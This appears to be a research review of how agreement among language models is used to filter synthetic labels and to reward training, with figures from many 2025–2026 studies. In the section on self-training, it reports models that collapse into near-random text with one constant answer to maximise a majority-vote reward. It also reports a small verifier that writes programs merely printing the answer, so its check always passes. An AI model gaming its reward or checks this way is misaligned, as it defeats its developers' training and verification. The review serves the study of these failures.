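| Kept by the first judge | 114 | 96 (84.2%) |
| Kept by both judges | 104 | 88 (84.6%) |
| Deleted | 46 | 22 (47.8%) |

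The filter removed 24 of the 40 wrong labels, but also 22 correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the first judge. The second deleted ten more pairs, eight of them correctly labeled, and raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. A filter improves a dataset only to the extent that the items it deletes are worse than those it keeps, and the pairs the second judge deleted were barely worse.

The filter removed the largest share of pairs for the criterion that was most difficult to judge. It kept 52% of the pairs about clear communication, compared with 84% of those about friendliness. Filtering raised accuracy from 62% to 81% for clear communication and from 90% to 93% for friendliness. Each of these figures comes from 50 pairs or fewer.

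Chang and colleagues repaired much of the imbalance by rerunning the agents up to twice whenever the filter deleted a pair. They ended with 1,000 pairs, including 355 about friendliness and 316 about clarity. But people rated only pairs from the first attempt, and 230 of the final pairs came from later attempts. Repeated attempts give a wrong label more chances to pass, so those 230 may be less accurate. Subtle comparisons were harder to replace, and the researchers filled only 84% of the planned places for comparisons between acceptable and bad performance, compared with 96% for those between good and bad.

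The 84.6% is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about which run was better. All three made the same choice on only 51% of the pairs, so some of the labels counted as wrong may be matters of taste.

### Agreement that something is absent

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others. *CAUTION* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used agreement among three statistical algorithms, not language models, to decide which arrows to draw. For each pair of variables, each algorithm could propose an arrow in either direction, an arrow of unknown direction or no arrow. The system accepted unanimous answers and could consult a language model only about the rest.

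On a 76-variable network for diagnosing printer faults, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of the pairs, and 99.6% of those answers were right. On a 32-variable network for treating waste water, they agreed on 93.8%, and 92.7% of those answers were right.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs of variables have no arrow between them. Always answering "no arrow" would be correct for 96.1% of pairs in the printer network and 86.7% in the water network.

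The water network shows how agreement can hide the loss of rare items. The network has 66 true arrows, and the algorithms were unanimously wrong on about 34 pairs. Since the final graph contained very few false arrows, nearly all of those 34 must be true arrows that every algorithm missed. The final graph had about 39 errors, so most of them came from pairs that the system never referred to the language model because the algorithms agreed. The model might have known about some of the missing arrows from its general knowledge.

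The system also used the unanimous answers to estimate how reliable the language model was. If the model correctly proposed an arrow that all three algorithms had missed, the system would count it as an error. Even so, the full system matched or beat every competing method on two standard accuracy measures across all six networks. In further tests, accepting only the unanimous arrows left out many true ones, so the decisions about disputed pairs mattered a great deal.

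### Facts that models recall from memory

For the product records and customer-service runs, the judges had text to consult. In a closed-book dataset, models write facts from memory and a second model can check them only against its own memory, so shared misconceptions should do the most damage there.

Closed-book datasets can have few errors, though. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes 38 million short factual statements that a language model produced from memory. A person checked 200 of them against evidence from the web and found 94.5% true, 2% false and the rest unconfirmed. *LLMpedia* (2026) applied the same idea to whole encyclopedia articles by three families of models. A follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), covers about 1.3 million articles and concludes that the models' main failure is "silence, not error".

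A model that chooses its own topics can stick to those it has learned well, which keeps its error rate low. If the remaining errors are scattered, checking against a second model could catch some of them. But filtering by agreement would also delete facts that only one of the models has learned, so the data would omit even more than it already does.

The risk is greater when a developer chooses the topics and some are obscure. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measured what share of the facts in models' descriptions of rivers, natural disasters and cars were supported by reference texts.

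| Llama's supported facts, in English | Well-known subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 58% | 25% |
| Disasters | 72% | 43% |
| Cars | 53% | 32% |

In every category, more than half of the facts about obscure subjects lacked support. A checker that was wrong about 75% of facts on obscure rivers would improve the dataset only if it repeated the generator's mistake in less than a third of the cases where both were wrong. It may well stay below that threshold when the generator invents a length or date, but this is less likely if both models confuse an obscure river with the same famous one. GPT-5 was the most accurate model in every category, so a strong checker could make a substantial difference.

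Some important facts are also hard for models to recall because people seldom write about them. In *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026), four small models answered multiple-choice questions about medicines from memory. They were right on 36% to 59% of questions about what a drug treats, but on only 13% to 33% of questions about when patients should not take it. Some failures were refusals, which would not confirm a wrong label in a filter. Still, a filter that relied on models like these would be less dependable for warnings about a drug than for its uses.

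Even unanimous answers can be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight of a system's candidate answers agreed. On three standard tests, 13.4% to 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a fourth, which had specialist-level questions, 29% of the questions produced a unanimous answer, and 79% of those answers were wrong, so a developer who kept only those answers would have built a dataset made up mostly of errors. The candidates probably came from one model in each case, and a mixed panel might do better.

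### Hard items and minority answers

A filter may be unable to distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a hard question, because the checker's answer can differ from the label in both cases. *FLAMES* (2025) compares six ways of filtering synthetic mathematics problems, including one that keeps a problem only if at least two attempted solutions reach the same answer. The researchers warn that such filters can remove legitimate problems, especially harder ones.

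It is hard to tell afterwards how often this has happened. *STaD* (2026) filtered a set of 1,324 hard mathematics problems and kept 773. A Granite model with 8 billion parameters solved 46.4% of the remaining problems, compared with 36.6% of the original set, which implies that it solved only 23% of the deleted ones. *STaD* concludes that the deleted problems were mostly ambiguous or faulty, and not especially hard, but deleting hard problems would also have raised the model's score. The mix of topics stayed broadly similar, but a filter can remove the hardest problems from every topic without changing that mix. Someone would have to inspect a sample of the deleted problems to settle the question.

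Some developers deliberately delete difficult examples. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for unsafe requests. They discarded the 20% of examples whose labels a small model found least predictable, as likely outliers, and then looked for hard but useful examples among the rest. They chose 20% as a rule of thumb. If fewer than a fifth of the labels were wrong, the discarded examples must have included correctly labelled ones, and some of these may have been disguised requests, which are the most important for a safety classifier to learn.

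*FaithLens* (2025), which trains a model to detect claims that a source text doesn't support, tries to prevent this kind of narrowing. The researchers note that filtering for correct labels can leave data concentrated on certain tasks and types of error, so they also tested whether each example helped a model with other, different examples, and kept those that did.

Filters do not always remove unusual items. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a model reviewed 31,777 synthetic questions about German law, with access to the relevant statute, and kept 23,905. It mostly deleted faulty and repetitive questions, and did not single out the rare ones that drew on several sections of a statute. Because the model could consult the statute, it did not automatically treat unusual questions as doubtful.

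Deletion and relabelling are hardest to justify when a question has more than one defensible answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on questions about obscure facts that have several verified answers. If two models give different verified answers, both are right, but a filter that requires agreement would delete the item, and a vote would keep only the more popular answer.

The same happens with judgments on which people legitimately differ, such as whether a joke is offensive. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on data labelling, describes how majority voting suppresses minority views on such questions, and how datasets score higher on standard quality measures when they contain less disagreement. Some of the researchers it covers instead keep the full spread of answers, recording, for example, that 70% of raters found a joke offensive and 30% did not. But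 if the raters are language models, the 30% might come from models that share a quirk, and might not reflect any person's view. The spread of the models' answers is therefore no substitute for asking the people concerned.

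## Training a model on labels chosen by agreement

The filters in the previous section run once, before training begins. Developers can also use agreement during training, as the reward. The model answers each question many times, a program takes the most common answer as the label, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. The updated model then produces the next labels, so training can repeatedly reinforce its mistakes.

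Most experiments that train a model on labels chosen by agreement take votes among samples of one model, so they test self-consistency rather than agreement between models. But a group of models trained on its own consensus would go through the same loop of producing labels and then learning from them.

### The loop and its gains

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without access to the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. The most common final answer becomes the label, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The model trains on 32 of the solutions, and the process repeats with the updated model.

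Only differences between rewards affect training. If 40 of 64 solutions match the label, the average reward is 0.625, so each matching solution counts as +0.375 and each of the others as −0.625. If all 64 match, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on the model.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The researchers trained each model separately on each test.

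| Model | Competition mathematics | Mixed mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and exceed what the model would gain by always giving its original majority answer. On the mixed mathematics problems, a majority vote over 64 samples from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4% of the time, while the trained model's single answers were right 83.4% of the time. Training on one test also improved the model's results on the others.

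Some of the improvement may have little to do with the labels. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a related model, Qwen3-4B, on correct labels. The share of its responses with a final answer the marking program could read rose from 67% to 84% in eight training steps. They also cite evidence that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The smaller gains for Llama may therefore better indicate how much majority labels contribute.

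### How the model learns to agree with itself

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on others. On two of the sets, majority labels worked about as well as correct ones. On the third, which had about 17,000 mostly competition problems, accuracy at first rose as fast with majority labels as with correct ones. With majority labels it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while with correct labels it kept improving.

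The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to respond to every question with almost random text followed by the same final answer. This maximizes the reward, because a model that answers 1 to everything always agrees with itself. The same thing happened on one of the other two problem sets when training continued for more than two passes.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training at peak accuracy, which they could detect using a labelled sample of just 1% of the training problems. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which greatly delayed the collapse. The third was to take the original model's votes once and use them as fixed labels. A model that drifts towards answering 1 then loses its reward on every question with a different stored label. This kept training stable and gave results similar to those of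 updated labels, but the original model's mistakes remain in the labels.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed labels with updated ones on two other models. The figures are average percentages of correct answers on six mathematics and science tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 19.2 |
| Majority labels, updated | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| Majority labels, fixed in advance | 43.1 | 32.8 |
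| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 35.8 |
| Correct labels | 51.4 | 39.6 |

Fixing the labels helped only slightly. For Qwen3-4B, it produced 38% of the gain from correct labels.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the TTRL method to five small models on six tests. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations. In the other seven, it fell or the training collapsed. In one of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on a test of 30 very hard problems fell from only 0.8% to zero, while the agreement among its samples rose towards 100%.

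The same model's accuracy fell much further on a larger set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, from 39.5% to 10.9%. These questions usually have ten options, so a model that always chose the same letter would score about 10%. The result may be another case of collapse to a single answer.

Wang and colleagues write that a majority label can be wrong because a model that is usually right produced an unlucky set of samples, or because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Taking more samples makes the first error less likely but the second more likely, just as adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely when each voter is usually wrong.

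### Withholding the reward when the vote is weak

Some methods reward an answer only if it wins clearly. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, explain why narrow wins are dangerous. The usual training algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards for that question, so each matching solution counts as

√((1 − f) / f)

where f is the share of solutions that match. If half of them match, each counts as 1. If the winning answer has only 10% of the votes, each counts as 3, so the algorithm pushes hardest towards the answers with the least support.

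Yan and colleagues give a positive reward only when the top answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and unusually uncertain. On one set of quantitative problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at 10.8% with TTRL and then got worse, but reached 43.1% with their method. On the same problems, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B did better with TTRL, reaching 33.5% compared with 29.5% with their method.

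RESTRAIN treats every answer as wrong when agreement is too weak, and otherwise divides the reward among several answers in proportion to a function of their votes. In the table above, Qwen3-4B's average score after training with RESTRAIN nearly matched its average after training on correct labels. That near match depends on two science-heavy tests, where RESTRAIN did better than training on correct mathematics answers. On the four mathematics tests, RESTRAIN achieved about 80% of the gain from correct labels.

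None of these thresholds stops a wrong answer that has 90% of the votes. *CoVerRL* (2026) tries to catch such errors by having the same model check the winning solutions before it trains on them, but the model may miss an error for the same reason it made it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular false answer gains votes from round to round, and adds outside tools to the vote. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of such methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

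### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of majority labels. They found that training a model on its own majority votes can correct wrong majorities, even though a vote can only return an answer the model already prefers. After 20 steps of this training, Qwen3-4B's majority had become right on 13 of 66 hard problems where it had been wrong (20%, compared with 7% from drawing new samples alone). It had become wrong on only 3 of 68 problems where it had been right. Hardly any of these problems were in the training data, so the model must have learned something from other problems that helped with these.

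This happens because each training update combines the effects of a whole batch of questions on the same parameters. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the researchers estimate that the update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

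Wrong labels therefore do serious harm only if their effects on the model point in the same direction. *Error coherence*, written γ, is the average alignment between the effects of wrong labels for different questions. It is 0 if the directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Wilson and colleagues split the combined effect of the wrong labels into two parts. One part lies along the update that correct labels would have produced, and only makes the step longer or shorter. The other part points sideways and takes the model somewhere else. If R is the length of the sideways part relative to the correct update, then

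R² = ε r² × (1 + (εB − 1)γ) / (1 + (B − 1)g)

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the share with wrong labels, r is the typical size of a wrong label's sideways effect relative to a correct label's whole effect, and g is the coherence of the correct labels' effects.

If γ is 0, the sideways effects partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of wrong labels. The effects of correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to B. R then shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. But if γ is above 0, R never falls below

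ε r √(γ / g)

however large the batch.

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, r is 1, and g is 0.02, close to the 0.022 that Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B on questions where the majority was right.

| Questions in the batch | R if γ is 0 | R if γ is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

With 16 questions, coherence hardly matters. With 4,096, unrelated errors have almost disappeared, while coherent ones have levelled off near the minimum of 0.30.

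### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues tested this account in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters by calculating the updates that majority labels and correct labels would produce from the same answers. They then estimated the cosine of the angle between the two updates in a very large batch, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite direction. The cosine was 1, within the margin of error, for all five models. In Qwen3-4B, the coherence of the majority vote's errors was at most 0.0004 before training, about the same as for random rewards.

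They also corrupted some of the correct rewards for one model's solutions. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a consistent rule, marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine, flipped at random | Cosine, flipped by the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
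| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The true cosine can't exceed 1, so the figures above 1 reflect estimation error. Random flips left the direction of the update intact even at 30%. Flipping the same share by the common rule turned the update slightly away from the correct direction.

Random errors still slow learning down. If each reward has a probability ε of being flipped, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the size of the correct one, so flipping 30% of rewards shrinks it to 40%. A developer can compensate with more or larger steps, but if the errors followed a rule, those steps would make matters worse.

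A developer who knows only that 10% of the labels are wrong can't tell whether the labels are safe to train on. An audit would also need to check the errors for patterns, such as a preference for long answers.

### Limits of the cancellation result

Wilson and colleagues' main result concerns the direction of a single update, but over a whole training run, correct labels still worked better than majority labels. On 500 mathematics problems, majority labels raised the accuracy of single answers almost as much as correct labels did (23.7 percentage points compared with 26.2). But they raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct labels raised it to 84.5%. The model trained on majority labels had mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer that a majority vote among its samples would already have given.

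There were also early signs of drift. Errors in successive updates tended slightly to point the same way, so they accumulated faster than unrelated errors would have. The gap between how often an answer matched the vote and how often it was correct grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in the run with majority labels, but stayed at 9 or 10 in the run with correct labels.

These runs trained one model with 4 billion parameters for 26 steps, on mathematics problems only. Shafayat and colleagues saw the collapse after hundreds of steps, so the two findings are compatible. Wrong labels may largely cancel out at first, until the model learns to earn the full reward by repeating one answer. From then on, nearly all the wrong labels would reinforce that answer, and γ would presumably be high. Shafayat and colleagues also used only 16 questions per step, while Wilson and colleagues used 256, and errors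 cancel less well in small batches.

Wilson and colleagues found that fixing labels in advance slows learning. At step 20, votes from the original model were right on 33% of the questions, almost as many as the current model's 35%, but the old labels produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for the current ones. Fixed labels do prevent drift, and updating them occasionally might speed up learning while still limiting drift.

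Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject, because correct labels on other algebra problems can teach a method that fixes the model's mistake on a given problem. Facts are less connected, so learning the lengths of a hundred rivers doesn't help a model date a battle. If the only label for that battle has the wrong date, and the model sees it many times, the model can learn the mistake even though it has nothing in common with other errors. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to do worst on widely shared misconceptions and on questions the model sees repeatedly, but they tested neither case.

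### Training on redrawn charts

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, found a case where training on agreement did harm. They wrote a program that draws the same data as a chart in eight styles, varying features such as the plotting software, colours and fonts. The correct answer to a question about the chart is the same in all eight styles and is known exactly from the program.

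Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, answered 64.4% of questions correctly from a single version and 70.1% by majority vote across all eight. The researchers then trained it on its own majority answers for 250 charts of five types, and also tested it on two types it hadn't trained on.

| Change over five runs, in percentage points | Chart types used in training | New chart types |
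|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority vote | −3.6 to −21.2 | −10.4 to −27.2 |
| Accuracy of single answers | Fell in three runs, rose by up to 1.0 in two | −8.4 to −18.8 |

On the new types, the model agreed with itself more in every run, even as it got more answers wrong. Where the majority answer had been wrong from the start, as on many scatter plots, training made the model give that wrong answer more consistently. Coherent errors could explain this. If the model misreads scatter plots in one way, many of the wrong labels reinforce that misreading. Khanbayov and Kurban didn't measure γ, though.

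Agreement is less informative when errors are concentrated. Suppose a model's wrong answers to a question always divide evenly among three alternatives. No wrong answer can then get more than a third of the votes, so any answer that does must be right. If the wrong answers divide evenly between two alternatives, the threshold is a half, and if they are all the same, no level of agreement guarantees that an answer is right. On questions where the tested models' majority was wrong, their errors were typically as concentrated as if they had only 1.3 to 1.5 alternatives. This puts the threshold at roughly 67% to 75%, and higher for the most concentrated errors. Training on agreement concentrates the answers further, which raises the threshold.

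The harm may not extend to other settings. Khanbayov and Kurban note that an earlier study of ordinary images reported gains from a similar method on nine tests. Their result comes from one model and one chart program, and the size of the loss varied widely between runs. Some of the loss on new chart types might come from training on only 250 examples, which can weaken a model's other skills even if the labels are correct.

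### Rewards from other models' votes

Using several models should help when their errors differ. Liu had a model write several solutions to each problem, then trained it only on those whose final answer matched the model's own majority answer, the consensus of other models, or the correct answer. On 500 mathematics problems, the gains were 1.5, 4.5 and 5.5 percentage points respectively. Training on other models' consensus did much better than training on the model's own majority answer, but the difference is only 15 problems, and it led to small losses on two other tests. In another experiment with a larger model, labels from other models produced a gain of 8.5 points, about 81% of the gain from correct labels.

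*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) traces the idea of training on labels chosen by agreement to co-training, a 1998 method in which two learners with different views of the same data supervise each other. Most of the recent methods use repeated samples from one model instead of different views.

*Co-RL* (2026) returns to the earlier approach by rewarding each model for matching the majority answer of another model, which can come from a different family. This reward makes it harder for one model to collapse on its own, because it can't earn the reward by repeating an answer the other model doesn't give. The two could still collapse together, since both would earn full rewards if they answered 1 to every question.

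*Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) describes a method in which several models vote on a shared label and all train on it. A model's vote counts for more if its own samples agree, which can give extra weight to a confident mistake. The earlier results for GPT-4.1 showed that the model that agrees with itself most isn't necessarily the most reliable.

The method trains the models to maximise agreement within the group, which can destroy the independence that made their vote useful. Suppose two models share a misconception and a third is right. Training pushes all three towards the misconception, and if the third model adopts it, the disagreement that could have exposed the error is gone. Developers who use such a method should therefore measure the correlation between the models' errors on labelled questions during training. If it rises, the group's vote is becoming less useful, even if every model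 is becoming more accurate.

### Effects on later generations of models

The same process could happen more slowly across the industry if developers train new models on data that older models have filtered by agreement. In the previous section's example of 10,000 claims, deleting the disputed ones left 8,725, and both models had mislabelled about 513 of those.

Suppose two developers train new models on these claims, and both models learn every label. Each is right on 94.1% of the claims, compared with the generator's 88.5% on the original set. The filter removed the errors that a second model could catch, but both new models learn the errors that remain. They therefore make exactly the same mistakes, and comparing their answers on these claims doesn't expose any of them.

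Real models don't learn every label, and they train on much other text, so the effect would be weaker. Wilson and colleagues' result suggests that scattered mistakes would tend to cancel out in training, while mistakes that follow a common pattern would be more likely to pass to the new models. If developers used different generators and checkers, the surviving errors would also differ more.

There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is. More accurate models tend to make more similar errors, which is consistent with the effect but could have other causes. The experiments in this section follow individual models or small groups through training, and don't show whether separately developed successors start making similar errors.

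Models that train on model-generated data can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse. Shafayat and colleagues list reliable verification and mixing in other data among the proposed remedies, and say it is still unclear how far the findings on model collapse apply to reinforcement learning. Verification by agreement would be a weak safeguard against shared errors, since it accepts them. Even a remedy that kept models accurate and their output varied could leave them with the same misconceptions.

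To test this directly, researchers could take two models from different families, train one copy of each on data filtered by agreement, and train another copy of each on an equal amount of data checked by people. They could then compare how often the two models trained on each kind of data give the same wrong answer to new questions. Measuring accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because in the example above the new models were more accurate than the old ones.

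## Checks that add information the models do not share

A check does not need to be very accurate to be more useful than another model's vote, if it errs on different questions. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 claims, each model mislabels 5% of the 9,000 ordinary claims and 70% of the 1,000 about popular misconceptions. Suppose the developer also has an external check, a test that uses information the models do not share, and it gives the wrong verdict on 20% of each kind of claim. This check is less accurate than the models, which are each wrong on 11.5% of all claims.

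| Keep the generator's label if | Claims left | Wrong overall | Correct misconception labels kept | Wrong among misconception labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other model agrees | 8,725 | 5.9% | 90 of 300 | 84.5% |
| Three other models agree | 7,579 | 3.2% | 8 of 300 | 97% |
| The external check agrees | 7,310 | 3.1% | 240 of 300 | 37% |

The external check performs as well as three extra models overall and far better on misconceptions. On those claims, each model that agrees with the label multiplies the odds that the label is wrong by 7/3, while the check cuts those odds to a quarter.

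Adding more models doesn't close the gap. In the first section's example, a very large panel was right on nearly all the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, or right on about 80% overall. If a single check is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question, 94.1% of the panel answers it confirms are right. But if the check is right on 95% of the straightforward questions and 20% of the misleading ones, as each model was, only 82.6% of the answers it confirms are right. So a developer needs to know which kinds of question a check gets wrong, as well as how many errors it makes.

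### What each kind of check can certify

Most external checks certify something narrower than the truth of an answer.

| Check | What a pass shows | How an error can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The program gave the expected output on the tests | The tests miss a case, or their author misunderstood the task in the same way |
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement differs from the question someone meant to ask |
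| Calculation tool | The arithmetic is right | The calculation is the wrong one for the problem |
| Source document | The document supports the claim | The document is wrong, or the reader misread it |
| Measurement | A quantity had this value, within the instrument's error | The instrument is biased, or it measured something slightly different |
| Human expert | A competent person accepts the claim | The expert shares the misconception or relied on a chatbot |

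The tools behind the first three checks were not trained on web text, so they can't have picked up popular misconceptions from it. Their weak point is that someone, often a language model, must first translate the question into a program or a formal statement. If the question is about simple interest on £1,000 invested at 5% for two years, but the model treats it as compound interest, a calculator will confirm £1,102.50 when the answer is £1,100.

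Measurements and experts can provide answers to questions that no program can settle. For example, the airlines' own data showed how accurate the flight websites were, which TruthFinder had estimated badly. Experts can supply knowledge that never reached the web, but they also learned from textbooks that the models were trained on.

### Adding a calculation tool to majority-vote training

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds an external check to the training loop in the previous section, where a model learns from its own majority answers. Another small language model, the verifier, writes a short Python program for each of the 64 solutions to a problem. It is instructed to work from the problem statement and use the solution only as a hint. An interpreter runs the program, and if the output matches the solution's final answer, that solution counts as five votes instead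 of one.

Suppose 44 solutions give the same wrong answer and 20 give the right one, and each solution that passes the check counts as five votes instead of one. If ten of the right solutions pass and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 60 votes to 44. If five of the wrong solutions also pass, the wrong answer wins by 64 votes to 60.

The plain majority was wrong much more often on harder problems. In a separate test, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of problems from MATH, a standard mathematics set, and on 4% to 76% of those from AIME, a harder American competition. They also point out that a verifier can't help if every attempt reaches the same wrong answer, because it has no correct answer to select.

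The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Test | Accuracy with majority labels | Accuracy with tool-verified labels | Labels that verification changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% | 74.6% | 12.9% |
| AMC | 48.9% | 50.9% | 10.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% | 5.4% |

The headline result is a 31.6% relative improvement on AIME, but that amounts to one and a half problems out of 30. The consistency of the gains is better evidence, since tool verification came out ahead in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests. On MATH-500, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on the two easiest levels and by 2.0 to 2.3 points on the three hardest. The paper describes the gain as growing with difficulty up to the hardest level, which is true only relative to each level's starting accuracy. Verification also changed far more labels on MATH-500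 than the small gain suggests, so many of the changes probably made no difference or did harm.

About half the improvement on AIME came from the verifier's judgment alone. The verifier raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3% without running code, and giving it a code interpreter added another 2.5 points. When the model verified its own answers with the interpreter, accuracy was 16.7%.

The verifier was right about only 73% of solutions, which explains why extra votes for solutions that passed worked better than discarding every solution that failed. Training with a much weaker verifier, which had half a billion parameters, did worse than training with plain majority labels. That verifier often copied the solution's answer into a program that only printed it, so the interpreter's output matched the answer whether or not it was correct, and the check added no information.

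The method also worked on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one, A says that B is a knave, and B says that they are of different types. The verifier turns these statements into logical constraints, and a solver called Z3 finds the only solution, in which A is a knave and B is a knight. Training on majority labels lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on solver-checked labels raised it to 78.5%. A solver can settle such a puzzle completely, but few factual claims have a comparable check.

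### Checking claims against retrieved pages

The usual external check for facts is retrieval, in which a program searches the web or a fixed collection and puts the results in the model's prompt. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. They scored the models by F-measure, which ranges from 0 to 1.

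Standard models answering from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and that of its smaller version by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search. When the researchers instead gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, scores rose by an average of 233%, and the best model reached 0.90.

These gains are weak evidence of how well models would judge claims that nobody has checked yet. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search put the right summary among the top three results for 96% of claims, so the model mostly had to find the answer and repeat it. With web search, GPT-4o also cited the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses. A developer with a trusted collection of answers should use it, but most synthetic data covers questions that have no such collection.

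Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated finding evidence from using it. A model with 9 billion parameters checked 293 claims, first against small collections of passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, then against full collections, including about twenty million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections, and more elaborate searches did not recover the loss. On Wikipedia, the loss came from claims that annotators had labelled as lacking enough evidence. The full collection may contain evidence the annotators missed, which would make some of those labels wrong.

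Finding the evidence did not guarantee a correct verdict either. With the small collections, the system wrongly reported insufficient evidence for 34 claims, although the model had all the necessary passages for 33 of them. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model read a passage that contradicted this and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, a validation rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". Rules like this had overturned a definite verdict in 18 of the 33 cases, and in the other 15 the model itself had not given one.

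Newer models also misuse documents. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 that measures how often models add unsupported claims when summarising a document. The latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models did so at rates from 6.5% to 19.2%, all higher than the 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The paper's own checker scored 79.5% on a public test of judging whether documents support claims, about level with the best published system. Even good checkers therefore make many mistakes when they compare claims with a document, although these may not be the same claims that models get wrong from memory.

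On obscure subjects, retrieval often finds no evidence for or against a claim. *LLMPEDIA* checks 20,092 claims from model-written encyclopedia articles against Wikipedia and selected web pages. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims the evidence confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share it contradicted stayed below 2%. The paper concludes that the model was not making more false claims about obscure subjects. But more than 40% of the claims about the most obscure subjects had no evidence either way, and an invented detail about a little-known person would usually be in that group.

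### Whether the pages are independent of the models

A retrieved page comes from outside the model but may contain the same errors. Models learned popular misconceptions from the web, where a search engine can also find them. This was already true when people wrote nearly all of the web.

Models now write part of the web too. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of the software that detects AI-written text. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text a model had written or edited, and that this share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. A checker that prefers well-connected sites will therefore find less of this text, but an obscure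 question may lead it to the least connected sites, which have the most.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. They ran an AI-text detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect, and about 16% appeared to be AI-written.

| Service | Cited pages that appeared to be AI-written |
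|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

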